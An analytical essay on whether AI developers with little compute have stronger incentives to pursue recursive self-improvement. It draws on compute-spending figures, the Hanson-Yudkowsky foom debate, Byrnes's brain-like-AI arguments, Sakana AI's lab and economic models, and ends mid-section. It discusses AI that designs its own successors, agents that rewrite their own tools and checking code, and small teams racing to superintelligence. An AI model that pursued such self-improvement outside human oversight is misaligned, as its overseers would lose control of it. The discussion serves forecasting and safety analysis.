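# Do developers with little compute have stronger incentives to pursue self-improving AI than well-funded labs?

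## Compute, efficiency and self-improvement: the background

In recursive self-improvement, AI improves the methods used to build AI, and the resulting AI then improves them further. Forecasters usually expect it, if it comes at all, from one of the few companies that can pay for the largest computing clusters, because bigger clusters have coincided with better models for more than a decade. An argument for expecting it elsewhere is that developers who cannot buy such clusters can still look for better methods, and have the most reason to build AI that finds those methods for them. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of what chips and methods each contribute to a model, and of how far apart rich and poor developers are.

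### What chips buy and what methods buy

Compute is the computing work used to train, test or run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, while investors use the money spent on chips. A language model begins as billions of random numbers, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, does useful tasks. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which improves capability fairly predictably. On the usual charts, each tenfold increase in training compute raises capability by a roughly similar amount.

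Better methods reduce the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that compute, so a method that halves it is twice as efficient. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that took about the same training compute as OpenAI's much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Both models are OpenAI's. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since better training data also raises efficiency, and Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the measured gain. Some of that data is the output of stronger models, and training on it is called distillation.

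Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a large lab can spend 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run and a small one 10²⁴, and both start with a method whose efficiency counts as 1. The small lab then finds a method that needs only a quarter of the compute for the same result. Researchers call that factor of four the method's compute-equivalent gain. The small lab now has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the gap has shrunk from tenfold to two and a half. If the large lab learns the method as well, its effective compute goes to 4 × 10²⁵ and the gap is tenfold again. (With a scale-dependent improvement, meaning one whose compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute, usually upward, the large lab would even come out further ahead.)

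Nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a set of economic models of AI progress, includes a narrower measure, the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. At the faster rate, one year of better methods gives the same gain as a cluster ten times the size; at the slower rate, that gain takes about two and a half years. At either rate, a small developer closes a tenfold compute gap only if it improves faster than its rivals, who are working on the same problem.

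The final training run is only one use of compute. Developers also use experimental compute to try out ideas beforehand, and inference compute to run trained models, whether for customers or for research inside the lab. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar pattern at two small Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

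A shortage of chips slows down research as well as limiting the size of the finished model. How much it slows research depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. If it is close to zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and extra researchers (human or artificial) are of little use without chips to test their ideas on. If it is well above one, extra researchers can largely make up for the missing chips.

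### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimates in its chip-users explorer that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The figures are uncertain (DeepMind could be using anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but on these estimates OpenAI has less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI. All five are well-funded, or "compute-rich", labs, meaning that they can train and run models at the largest current scale.

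A low-resource actor, or "compute-poor" developer, is one whose compute budget is at most a tenth of a leading lab's. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) are the best-documented examples because both went public in January 2026 and had to publish their costs. Epoch AI compared those costs with press reports of Anthropic's 2025 spending. The figures cover different periods, so the lower rows of the table scale each total to a full year, assuming steady spending.

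| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | All of 2025 | January–September 2025 | January–June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $4,100m | $142m | $183m |
| Inference compute | $2,700m | $38m | $9m |
| Both, scaled to a year | $6,800m | $240m | $384m |
| Anthropic's total as a multiple | – | 28 | 18 |

On these figures, Anthropic spent about eleven times as much on compute as the two Chinese firms together, which agrees with the "over ten times" in Epoch AI's essay. Part of the difference is that Anthropic had far more customers to serve. On R&D compute alone, which matters more for inventing better methods, Anthropic spent about seven times the pair's combined total, 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Zhipu, so Zhipu only just falls under the definition by that measure. The Anthropic figures are also less certain than the others because they come from projections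 that The Information reported in December 2025. Spending is also an imperfect measure of the number of operations, since firms pay different prices for different chips.

The sums in 2026 are much larger. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It still ran short of compute. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that half of that quarter's compute bill, $5.0 billion, went on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's commitments to future spending, old and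 new, total about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure.

MiniMax and Zhipu have published no comparable compute figures for 2026, but their half-year results set a rough ceiling, since revenue plus adjusted net loss is approximately a firm's total spending. Based on the figures in 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), a report in a Beijing business daily, MiniMax spent about $410 million and Zhipu about 2.9 billion yuan, or some $420 million at seven yuan to the dollar. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is more than ten times the two firms' combined spending on everything. If compute took the same share of their costs as in 2025, around 60 per cent, Anthropic's expense was about eighteen times their combined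 compute spending.

That suggests the gap has widened since 2025, at least for these two. According to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026), Zhipu's entire R&D spending grew by 33.6 per cent over the year, to 2.13 billion yuan, while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with little confidence, that the overall gap between American and Chinese labs had not changed much by then, but thought it might grow. Two firms are weak evidence about a whole country. Alibaba and ByteDance, for instance, can pay for chips out of very large existing businesses.

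### Who the low-resource actors are

The definition is relative, so it includes some very rich organisations. A developer could spend close to $5 billion on compute in 2026 and still count as compute-poor relative to OpenAI's $50 billion. Anthropic at its 2023 level of spending would now fall far below the threshold. Many low-resource actors are poor only in comparison with the largest labs, and a theory about how scarcity shapes their behaviour has to account for the quite large amount of research they can afford.

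The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so a Chinese developer may have money but be unable to buy the hardware it wants. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, had announced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made processors. Zhipu runs its models for customers on domestic chips at the scale of a hundred thousand cards, according to 吕 (2026), in *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*. By comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet came to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Cards of different makes are not equivalent one for one, but a cluster of that size is still large. Chinese labs also continue to rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives, Epoch AI concluded after reading more than 1,600 of their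 job postings.

Developers of open models, who publish a model's weights for anyone to download, overlap heavily with the Chinese firms. But releasing weights doesn't reliably indicate a small budget. Meta gave away its Llama models while building one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Start-ups are an even more mixed group, and one that persuades investors can stop being compute-poor within a couple of years, as Anthropic did.

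Academic groups and most states have no prospect of matching a leading lab's training run. A government with a national cluster of ten thousand H100s, all reserved for one AI project, would have a little over 0.5 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. University groups usually have much less than that, and researchers who want to work with large models often leave them for industry. Such groups and states can compete only on ideas that take little compute to test.

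### Four meanings of self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. In its loosest sense, the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology since the first tools. Writers confuse four activities in particular, and a developer with few chips is in a different position with respect to each.

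In ordinary research on efficiency, people make the improvements to AI. For example, engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devised a form of attention (the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones) that needs less memory, and a more efficient way of training models by trial and error.

In AI-assisted research, models write code, run experiments and propose ideas, while people choose the direction and judge the results. This is now everyday practice at the leading labs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. Rijo reported that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That is a company's forecast about its own products, in a document meant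 to list risks, but it does concern a well-funded lab.

Some agents rewrite their own tools. An agent is a model together with the software around it, including its instructions, its memory, the programs it can call and the code that checks its work. Such an agent can edit that software, keep the versions that score better on a test, and repeat the process while the model stays fixed. This requires no training run, so a university group can afford to try it, but the fixed model probably limits how much the edits can improve the agent.

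In a closed loop, AI designs, trains and tests its successor, which then takes over the job. Each round uses compute because it includes training a new model. Cunningham and colleagues mention a similar recent definition of recursive self-improvement, as a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. They prefer to ask whether the process would speed up, which is a separate question because a fully automated loop can still slow down if good ideas become harder to find with every round. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Roughly, this requires a one per cent gain in efficiency to raise the pace of further gains by more than one per cent.

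From here on, "self-improvement" without a qualifier means the closed loop, whether or not it accelerates. In practice, the line between this and AI-assisted research is blurred, because a lab hands tasks over to AI one after another, and it may be hard to say when its people stopped contributing anything important.

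## The argument that scarcity pushes small actors towards self-improvement

People usually make this argument in a sentence or two, in a company announcement or a forum comment, and leave out most of its steps. The full version is about an actor with few resources that wants to reach the frontier, meaning the capability of the best current models.

1. Reaching the frontier by scaling (training larger models on more chips) costs more than the actor can raise.
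2. Algorithmic improvement can replace compute, so a developer with better methods can match one with more chips.
3. A developer can find such improvements with little compute.
4. AI can do the finding, and the gains compound, because each improved AI is better at finding the next improvement.
5. No cheaper route gives the actor as much.

Hence the actor has more reason than a well-funded lab to pursue self-improving AI.

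The spending figures for 2025 and 2026 support premise 1 for MiniMax, Zhipu, universities and most states, though the premise stops applying to a start-up that wins over investors. "Do efficiency gains help small developers as much as large ones?" tests premise 2, and "Can better algorithms be found with little compute?" tests premise 3. "Can a self-improvement loop run on a small budget?" tests premise 4, and "Copying and distillation as cheaper routes" tests premise 5.

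Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A new method might cut training costs tenfold but still take thousands of chips to discover. Or a small lab's human researchers might find good methods with little compute but get no help from AI, in which case the lab should do ordinary efficiency research instead of pursuing a closed loop.

If the claims about algorithms (premises 2, 3 and 4) are true, they apply equally to rich and poor labs. Only the cost of scaling and the lack of a cheaper route are specific to small developers, and these show that small developers have fewer alternatives. Whether having fewer alternatives gives them a stronger incentive depends on what "stronger" means, which the next section discusses.

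### Seed AI and the small project

The idea of a machine that designs its own successor long predates the shortage of AI chips. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine potentially as bright as a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, and one to match the baby Newton only slightly more than that. The engineers would educate this last machine, show it how it was built, and have it design "a far more economical and larger machine". The successor would give more for the money, but it would also be bigger, and the explosion in science that Good expected would come only after somebody had paid for the expensive stage.

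I. J. Good gave the idea of self-improving AI its usual form in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes the passage at the start. Good's argument doesn't give developers with little compute any advantage over well-funded labs.

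Yudkowsky introduced the idea of the small builder to this debate. He coined the term "seed AI" for a program that understands its own source code and rewrites it to become more capable. In 2001 he guessed that seed AI would go "critical" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed forecasts. He later debated the economist Robin Hanson, on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, about whether a small project could outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains both exchanges.

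Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrote itself would be the first improver to increase its own ability to make improvements. Evolution improved living things for billions of years while natural selection itself hardly changed, and people have improved their science and technology with much the same brains throughout. He compared the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. An improver of fixed ability *m* adds the same amount each year, so capability after *t* years is *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If capability also sets the speed of improvement, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially. With several such feedbacks compounding, he expected progress either to peter out or to explode, since anything in between would need an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns. Neither equation has a term for compute. A project's budget would then matter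 for starting the feedback but hardly at all afterwards, so a small team could hope to win.

Hanson replied with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he had a skilled team working on that. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and it had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of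 builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's project was too weak because the brains using the tools stayed the same.

In 2011 Hanson said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how local the change would be at first, and much less about how fast it might eventually go. He argued that a small team could win only with an insight that made it vastly better at self-improvement than every other team. He cited Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's self-modifying program, whose growth soon stopped. Lenat thought this was because it had too little knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that Lenat had then spent many years feeding knowledge into a successor, Cyc, which hadn't taken off either. Yudkowsky thought AI needed good methods and well-chosen people free to try unusual ideas. He did not think anyone would succeed by deciding to "throw warm computers at the problem".

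That last remark has aged badly. The leading models of 2026 came from organisations that did throw computers at the problem, and a great many small improvements went into them, much as Hanson expected. Hanson had also listed the things that make competitors unequal, and Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. It includes differences in resources, which favour the rich, and leaks of information, which let others copy the leader. A small project with a good idea is badly placed on both counts unless it can keep a secret. (Yudkowsky told the audience in 2011, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.)

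Both men were arguing about whether a small project *could* win, and said little about who would most want to try. Hanson granted that with so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might tempt someone to invest in UberTool, but a large prize is an incentive for well-funded developers as well as small ones.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the idea of seed AI and credited Yudkowsky with the term. He thought that copying a human brain in software would take a large organisation, but that AI might come from a large research programme, a small group, or even a lone programmer who added the last missing idea to decades of other people's work.

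### A brain in a box in a basement

Large language models (LLMs) improved fairly steadily and at enormous cost, which made it look much less likely that a small project could build self-improving AI. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) still defends the idea. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work on the same principles as the brain, thinks that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm and that a kind not yet discovered would need far less compute.

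Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as a roughly uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million units, whose design has to fit into a fairly small genome. It let people invent farming, science and rockets without being redesigned. If that is right, there is a learning method that does more than LLMs with much less compute, and nobody yet knows how it works. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind from scratch would take about one consumer gaming chip and a thousandth of the compute developers used for LLMs in 2022. He takes GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the 2022 figure, so the training run would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. At the price one reader quoted in the comments, about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the run would cost about $13,000. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish within weeks.

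He also expects the last stage of research to be short. He allows for perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work, over at most about two calendar years, between the new method's first impressive result and superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field). Tens of thousands of actors could then train such a system. He estimated that the method itself was "probably" 5 to 25 years away, and he very much hopes that the people looking for it will fail until there is a good plan for making it safe.

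All this would help a compute-poor developer reach the frontier, but it supports only part of the scarcity argument. Byrnes doesn't think self-improvement would contribute much. He expects that by the time the new AI was good at AI research, it would be good at nearly everything else too, and improving itself would only shorten an already short period. A small lab that believed him would look for the new algorithm, perhaps by studying brains and experimenting with toy models, and would have no reason to build a closed loop first.

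Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the main objection in a comment on the essay. Greenblatt argues that someone will have an inefficient version of a new paradigm before anyone has the efficient one, and that the inefficient version will first become useful on a very large cluster. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before a gaming chip can train a superintelligence, someone with far more hardware will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine early versions of the new method with LLMs, which would make the change even more gradual.

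He supported this with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and that Byrnes had used as an example of a system quickly surpassing human ability. Greenblatt estimated that going from the level of a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes about 30 to 300 times as much compute. The lower figure is close to the ratio between Anthropic's compute spending and MiniMax's in 2025. If the new paradigm behaved similarly, the smaller firm might have a system that performed like a good amateur while the larger had one that no human could beat. Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance that a team with less than 32 H100s' worth of compute would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any better-resourced group had built powerful AI.

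Byrnes answered that a brain-like system would do nothing impressive until it was almost complete, so there would be no long stage in which a big cluster helped. Another commenter doubted this because evolution keeps only changes that are useful at the time. The commenter argued that the brain's algorithm is therefore probably a series of innovations that were each useful on their own, and that people copying it could get some benefit from an unfinished version. Byrnes replied that the unfinished versions might still do nothing that LLMs couldn't already do.

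Greenblatt's argument seems stronger. It assumes only that a half-finished method works somewhat and works better with more chips, as has been usual in machine learning, so it could hold even if LLMs stop improving. The small team's best hope is that rich labs don't notice the method in time. That could happen if the method looks like a niche curiosity until late in its development, as Byrnes expects. But he also expects the crucial work to come from researchers who publish their papers and code for anyone to read.

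Byrnes expected LLMs to remain an ordinary research tool in the search for a new paradigm, much like a programming library, and said he wasn't sure he cared whether they found it by themselves. That possibility matters a good deal for incentives, because if AI can find new learning algorithms, the developers who can run the most AI systems as researchers have an advantage in that search too.

### Sakana AI's "structural necessity"

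A reader's comment under *Foom & Doom 1* gives the scarcity argument in its simplest form. The reader thought government limits on compute would bring powerful AI sooner because labs "would be forced to innovate due to the compute limit". These labs are rich and the scarcity comes from a law, so the comment is about how scarcity affects developers of any size.

The clearest statement from a developer that is actually short of compute came in June 2026, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. The company describes Japan's compute as large by global standards but modest beside that of the biggest cloud companies. In this setting, it says, compute-efficient self-improvement is "not a preference but a structural necessity". It wants methods that need few attempts to find a good solution, and whose gains compound on "national, rather than hyperscale,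 compute budgets". It expects that, if it succeeds, countries and institutions that could never compete on cluster size will build advanced AI of their own.

This covers most of the numbered argument: scaling costs too much for Japan, better methods can make up the difference, a modest budget is enough to find them, and AI will do the searching. But Sakana AI compares self-improvement only with brute-force scaling, and a Japanese developer could also take the cheaper option of adapting somebody else's open model. Self-improvement is necessary only for a developer that insists on reaching the frontier by its own methods, and needing it doesn't affect the chance of success.

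Sakana AI supports its optimism with several of its own research systems and two analogies. The first is that Japanese manufacturers became dominant without abundant natural resources by continually improving the factory floor, and the second is that human intelligence evolved under strict constraints. The second analogy is weaker than it looks, because although a human brain runs on very little power, evolution took an immense number of organisms and hundreds of millions of years to produce it. A small developer needs a design that takes few resources to find as well as to run.

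The company also has an obvious interest in making the claim. It says that Japan's national strategy for sovereign AI infrastructure gives the laboratory institutional support, and a firm that hopes for such support has reason to present a national shortage as an advantage. It is also recruiting. Sakana AI's advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff RSI Lab*, invites applicants to "bend the scaling curve", and the work includes managing "massive distributed compute topologies", so the laboratory evidently plans to use a fair amount of hardware. The argument may still be right, but the announcement is poor evidence that scarcity led to the research programme.

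Outside reports on Sakana AI's plan were cautious. WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the company does not claim today's models can reinvent themselves at full scale without people. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* calls the plan a plausible research direction and a strategic bet, with no proof so far that self-improving systems can offset the advantage of large data centres. Sakana AI itself writes that frontier work on recursive self-improvement is happening almost exclusively inside the world's two largest compute clusters, apparently meaning those of the United States and China. This makes it harder to argue that scarcity is the main motive, because the developers with the least need to save compute are already pursuing self-improvement.

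### With and without a new paradigm

Sakana AI and Byrnes both expect small developers to achieve a lot with little compute, but for different reasons, and evidence about one case often has no bearing on the other. If AI continues to consist of LLMs and their close relatives, the argument depends on how much compute better methods have saved and who has benefited. Those measurements are of very little use if someone discovers a quite different kind of AI.

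The size of the gains within today's methods is disputed, and Byrnes thinks they are smaller than most people believe. He estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that, apart from the transformer (the design on which nearly all LLMs rest), improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of ten, or about 30 per cent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He roughly divides that 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning the software to the hardware and 8 for better data.

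Excluding hardware improvements, the saving is a hundredfold over seven years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency in general is tenfold a year. At the slower rate, a small developer that got a year ahead of its rivals would still be far behind a lab with twenty times its compute. Byrnes presents his breakdown as a plausible guess and says he has no experience training LLMs. The breakdown is also for a very small model, so the true figure for larger ones could well be higher.

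An undiscovered paradigm would have its own relationship between compute and performance. Byrnes also expects that it would not depend on training data for its abilities, so it would not get the large savings that LLMs got from better data. He expects its training runs to take so little compute that researchers could test ideas much faster than they can with LLMs. He sees the record of LLMs as mild support for his view that people get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start on a new method, but he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence either way. His own estimates show how much the two cases can differ, since he thinks that efficiency gains in LLMs have been modest and that the next paradigm will need almost no compute.

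Even for LLMs, past algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to future progress. Many of the improvements so far have been scale-dependent, meaning they help more at larger amounts of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against extrapolating from the past. It also says scale-dependence could be part of an argument either for or against a software-only explosion in AI progress, depending on the rest of the model.

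Sakana AI talks about leapfrogging the current paradigm, but its research uses current foundation models (large general-purpose models, mostly LLMs), so measurements of today's methods are a fair test of its bet, though not of Byrnes's. The two bets also suit different kinds of small developer. Efficiency research on LLMs can produce a cheaper model within months, which a start-up can show to its investors. A new paradigm, as Byrnes says, will struggle to attract attention or make money until it does something that LLMs can't, and he thinks it may be decades away. A university group or a patient government could perhaps wait that long, but a company that has to raise more funding within two years probably couldn't.

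## What a "stronger incentive" means

A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it can earn if it does the research minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of economic work on competition and innovation, starts from this definition, and it works well for one firm deciding whether to go ahead. It is less helpful for comparing two developers of very different sizes, because "stronger" could then refer to any of four things:

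- Money value, or how many dollars the improvement is worth to the developer.
- Return, or that value divided by the cost of the research.
- Budget share, or the fraction of its spending that the developer should put into the research.
- Willingness to gamble, or how readily the developer should give up a safe, modest gain for a small chance of a huge one.

### One improvement, two budgets

Suppose a rich lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and a poor developer spends $100 million. (Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and MiniMax spent more than $200 million in 2025.) A research programme then doubles algorithmic efficiency. This gives the rich lab the equivalent of another $10 billion of compute and the poor developer the equivalent of another $100 million. Measured in dollars, the rich lab's incentive is a hundred times stronger. In *GATE*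 (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the gain from better software also grows with the amount of compute a developer owns, because better software improves every chip it already has, while better hardware improves only the new ones.

The return depends on whether the research costs every developer the same amount or a share of its compute budget. If it costs each of them $150 million, the rich lab gains $9.85 billion and the poor developer loses $50 million. The cost could be fixed like this if, for example, a method has to be tested in a full-sized training run before anyone can trust it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of one frontier run at about $500 million, five times the poor developer's budget for the year. If the research instead costs 2 per cent of each developer's compute budget, the rich lab spends $200 million, the poor developer spends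 $2 million, and both get back $50 for every dollar.

Suppose the developer with little compute can't buy more chips at ordinary prices, perhaps because of export controls. Extra compute might then be worth five times its market price to it, and doubling efficiency would be worth $500 million.

| | Rich lab | Poor developer | Poor developer that cannot buy chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of doubled efficiency | $10bn | $100m | $500m |
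| Gain or loss if research costs $150m | +$9.85bn | −$50m | +$350m |
| Value per dollar if research costs $150m | 67 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| $150m as a share of yearly compute spending | 1.5% | 150% | 150% |
| Value per dollar if research costs 2% of compute | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| The same, with the compute used up in research also valued at five times its price | – | – | 50 |

The return of 250 to 1 is too high because it values the compute gained at five times its price, but not the compute used in the experiments. Valuing both the same way raises the cost of the research to $10 million for this developer and brings the return back to 50 to 1. A shortage of chips therefore raises the return only on research that uses something other than chips, such as researchers' time. Even at five times the market price, the doubling is worth only a twentieth as much in money to this developer as to the rich lab.

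Suppose a developer with budget *B* spends *R* on research and the rest on compute, and efficiency is proportional to *R*^θ, with θ below one so that returns diminish. Effective compute is then proportional to *R*^θ(*B* − *R*), which is largest when *R*/*B* = θ/(1 + θ), so the best share to spend on research doesn't depend on the size of the budget. If θ is 0.25, both developers should spend 20 per cent on research. The rich lab still spends a hundred times as much on research and, if neither learns from the other, ends up about 3.2 times as efficient, so the gap between them grows.

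A set-up cost changes this. If the first $10 million of research produces nothing, the best share to spend on research rises to 28 per cent for the poor developer and hardly changes for the rich lab. By this measure the poor developer has the stronger incentive, even though more than a third of its research spending goes on the set-up cost.

### Whether efficient labs want fewer chips

The $10 billion figure assumes that the rich lab has a use for twice the effective compute. If it already had enough, doubling efficiency would only halve its bill, saving $5 billion. After DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, which took far less compute than comparable ones, many commentators expected similar savings and predicted that labs would buy fewer chips.

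Epoch AI argued the opposite, for two reasons. Better algorithms raise the performance a lab can expect from a very large training run, which makes such runs more attractive. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them. Whether total spending rises depends on how easily AI can replace other things people buy, especially human labour. When the price of AI falls, the share of spending in the economy that goes to AI grows if the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods is above one, and shrinks if it is below one.

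Compute spending rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. That makes it unlikely that efficiency strongly reduces spending, but investors might have spent just as much on chips without the better algorithms. Epoch AI also describes a contrary case, in which American spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper, possibly because most people already had the machines they wanted. Demand for chatbots could level off in the same way, but demand for AI that can do most remote work probably wouldn't for a long time, so Epoch AI expects spending to keep rising.

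If that is right, better algorithms make a well-funded lab's next cluster a better investment, so the lab has reason to pursue them even while it can still get more chips. It might stay interested in efficiency even after it is no longer willing to buy more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut their investment in scaling if revenue disappoints, and that progress would then depend more on algorithms.

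### Access and performance

When training becomes more efficient, developers can reach an old level of performance for less money or a new level for the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. They write *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, *p* is the performance of the resulting model, and *f* improves as chips and algorithms improve. Their example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

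Suppose a new capability takes $20 billion of compute at today's efficiency, and efficiency doubles every year for everyone. The rich lab, with $10 billion, reaches it after one year. The poor developer, with $100 million, needs a 200-fold improvement and waits more than seven and a half years. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the poor developer waits about two years and four months and reaches the capability two years after the rich lab. At either rate, the rich lab will have more advanced capabilities by then.

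This affects incentives in a way that isn't part of the scarcity argument. A university or state that only needs a certain level of capability can get it by waiting, so it has little reason to fund the research. A small developer that wants to be the first to reach a new level needs a large improvement that its rivals can't copy.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay fixed, that everyone gets the same improvements and that developers can use only the models they train, then relax all three assumptions. Large investors have raised their spending faster than others and now publish less about their methods, both of which increase their lead. They might also use capable models as automated researchers, and a bigger lead would give them more and better ones. But some large developers release their models' weights and others sell access, so small developers can use models that they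 couldn't have trained.

If useful performance has a ceiling, a better method helps small developers more than well-funded labs. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method is worth almost nothing to the leader in that field, but developers still below the ceiling can use it to catch up. The reverse is true in fields such as share trading and litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent and even a slight lead can be very valuable. The incentive to improve general-purpose AI depends on which kind of field it resembles, and nobody has yet found a ceiling on its useful performance.

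Measurements of LLMs fit this picture fairly well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements that all developers shared made training 7.5 times as efficient. Technical progress mattered most below the frontier. The study also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. That advantage would offset most of a hundredfold gap in budgets. But 61 is the largest difference in the data, and it supports the scarcity argument only if the more efficient developers are those with smaller budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they are, because it finds that many improvements depend on scale and help larger developers more.

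### Scarcity as a spur to invention

The oldest economic support for the scarcity argument comes from John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that uses less of whatever has become expensive. Economic historians have applied this to labour. H. J. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because they were short of workers. Robert Allen has argued that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain and slowly in France and India because only British wages were high enough to make it profitable.

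*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) works out when this reasoning holds. Scarcity makes saving labour more attractive, but it also leaves fewer workers to use a new technology and lower profits to pay for it. Scarcity encourages innovation if the technology lowers the value of one more worker, and discourages it if the technology raises that value. In one of the paper's examples, the technology moves tasks from workers to machines, which lowers the value of an extra worker. In that example, a minimum wage that raises pay by a quarter cuts employment almost in half, and the level of technology rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

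The same idea applies to AI, with chips in place of workers. The question is whether better algorithms make an additional chip more or less valuable. There are three cases.

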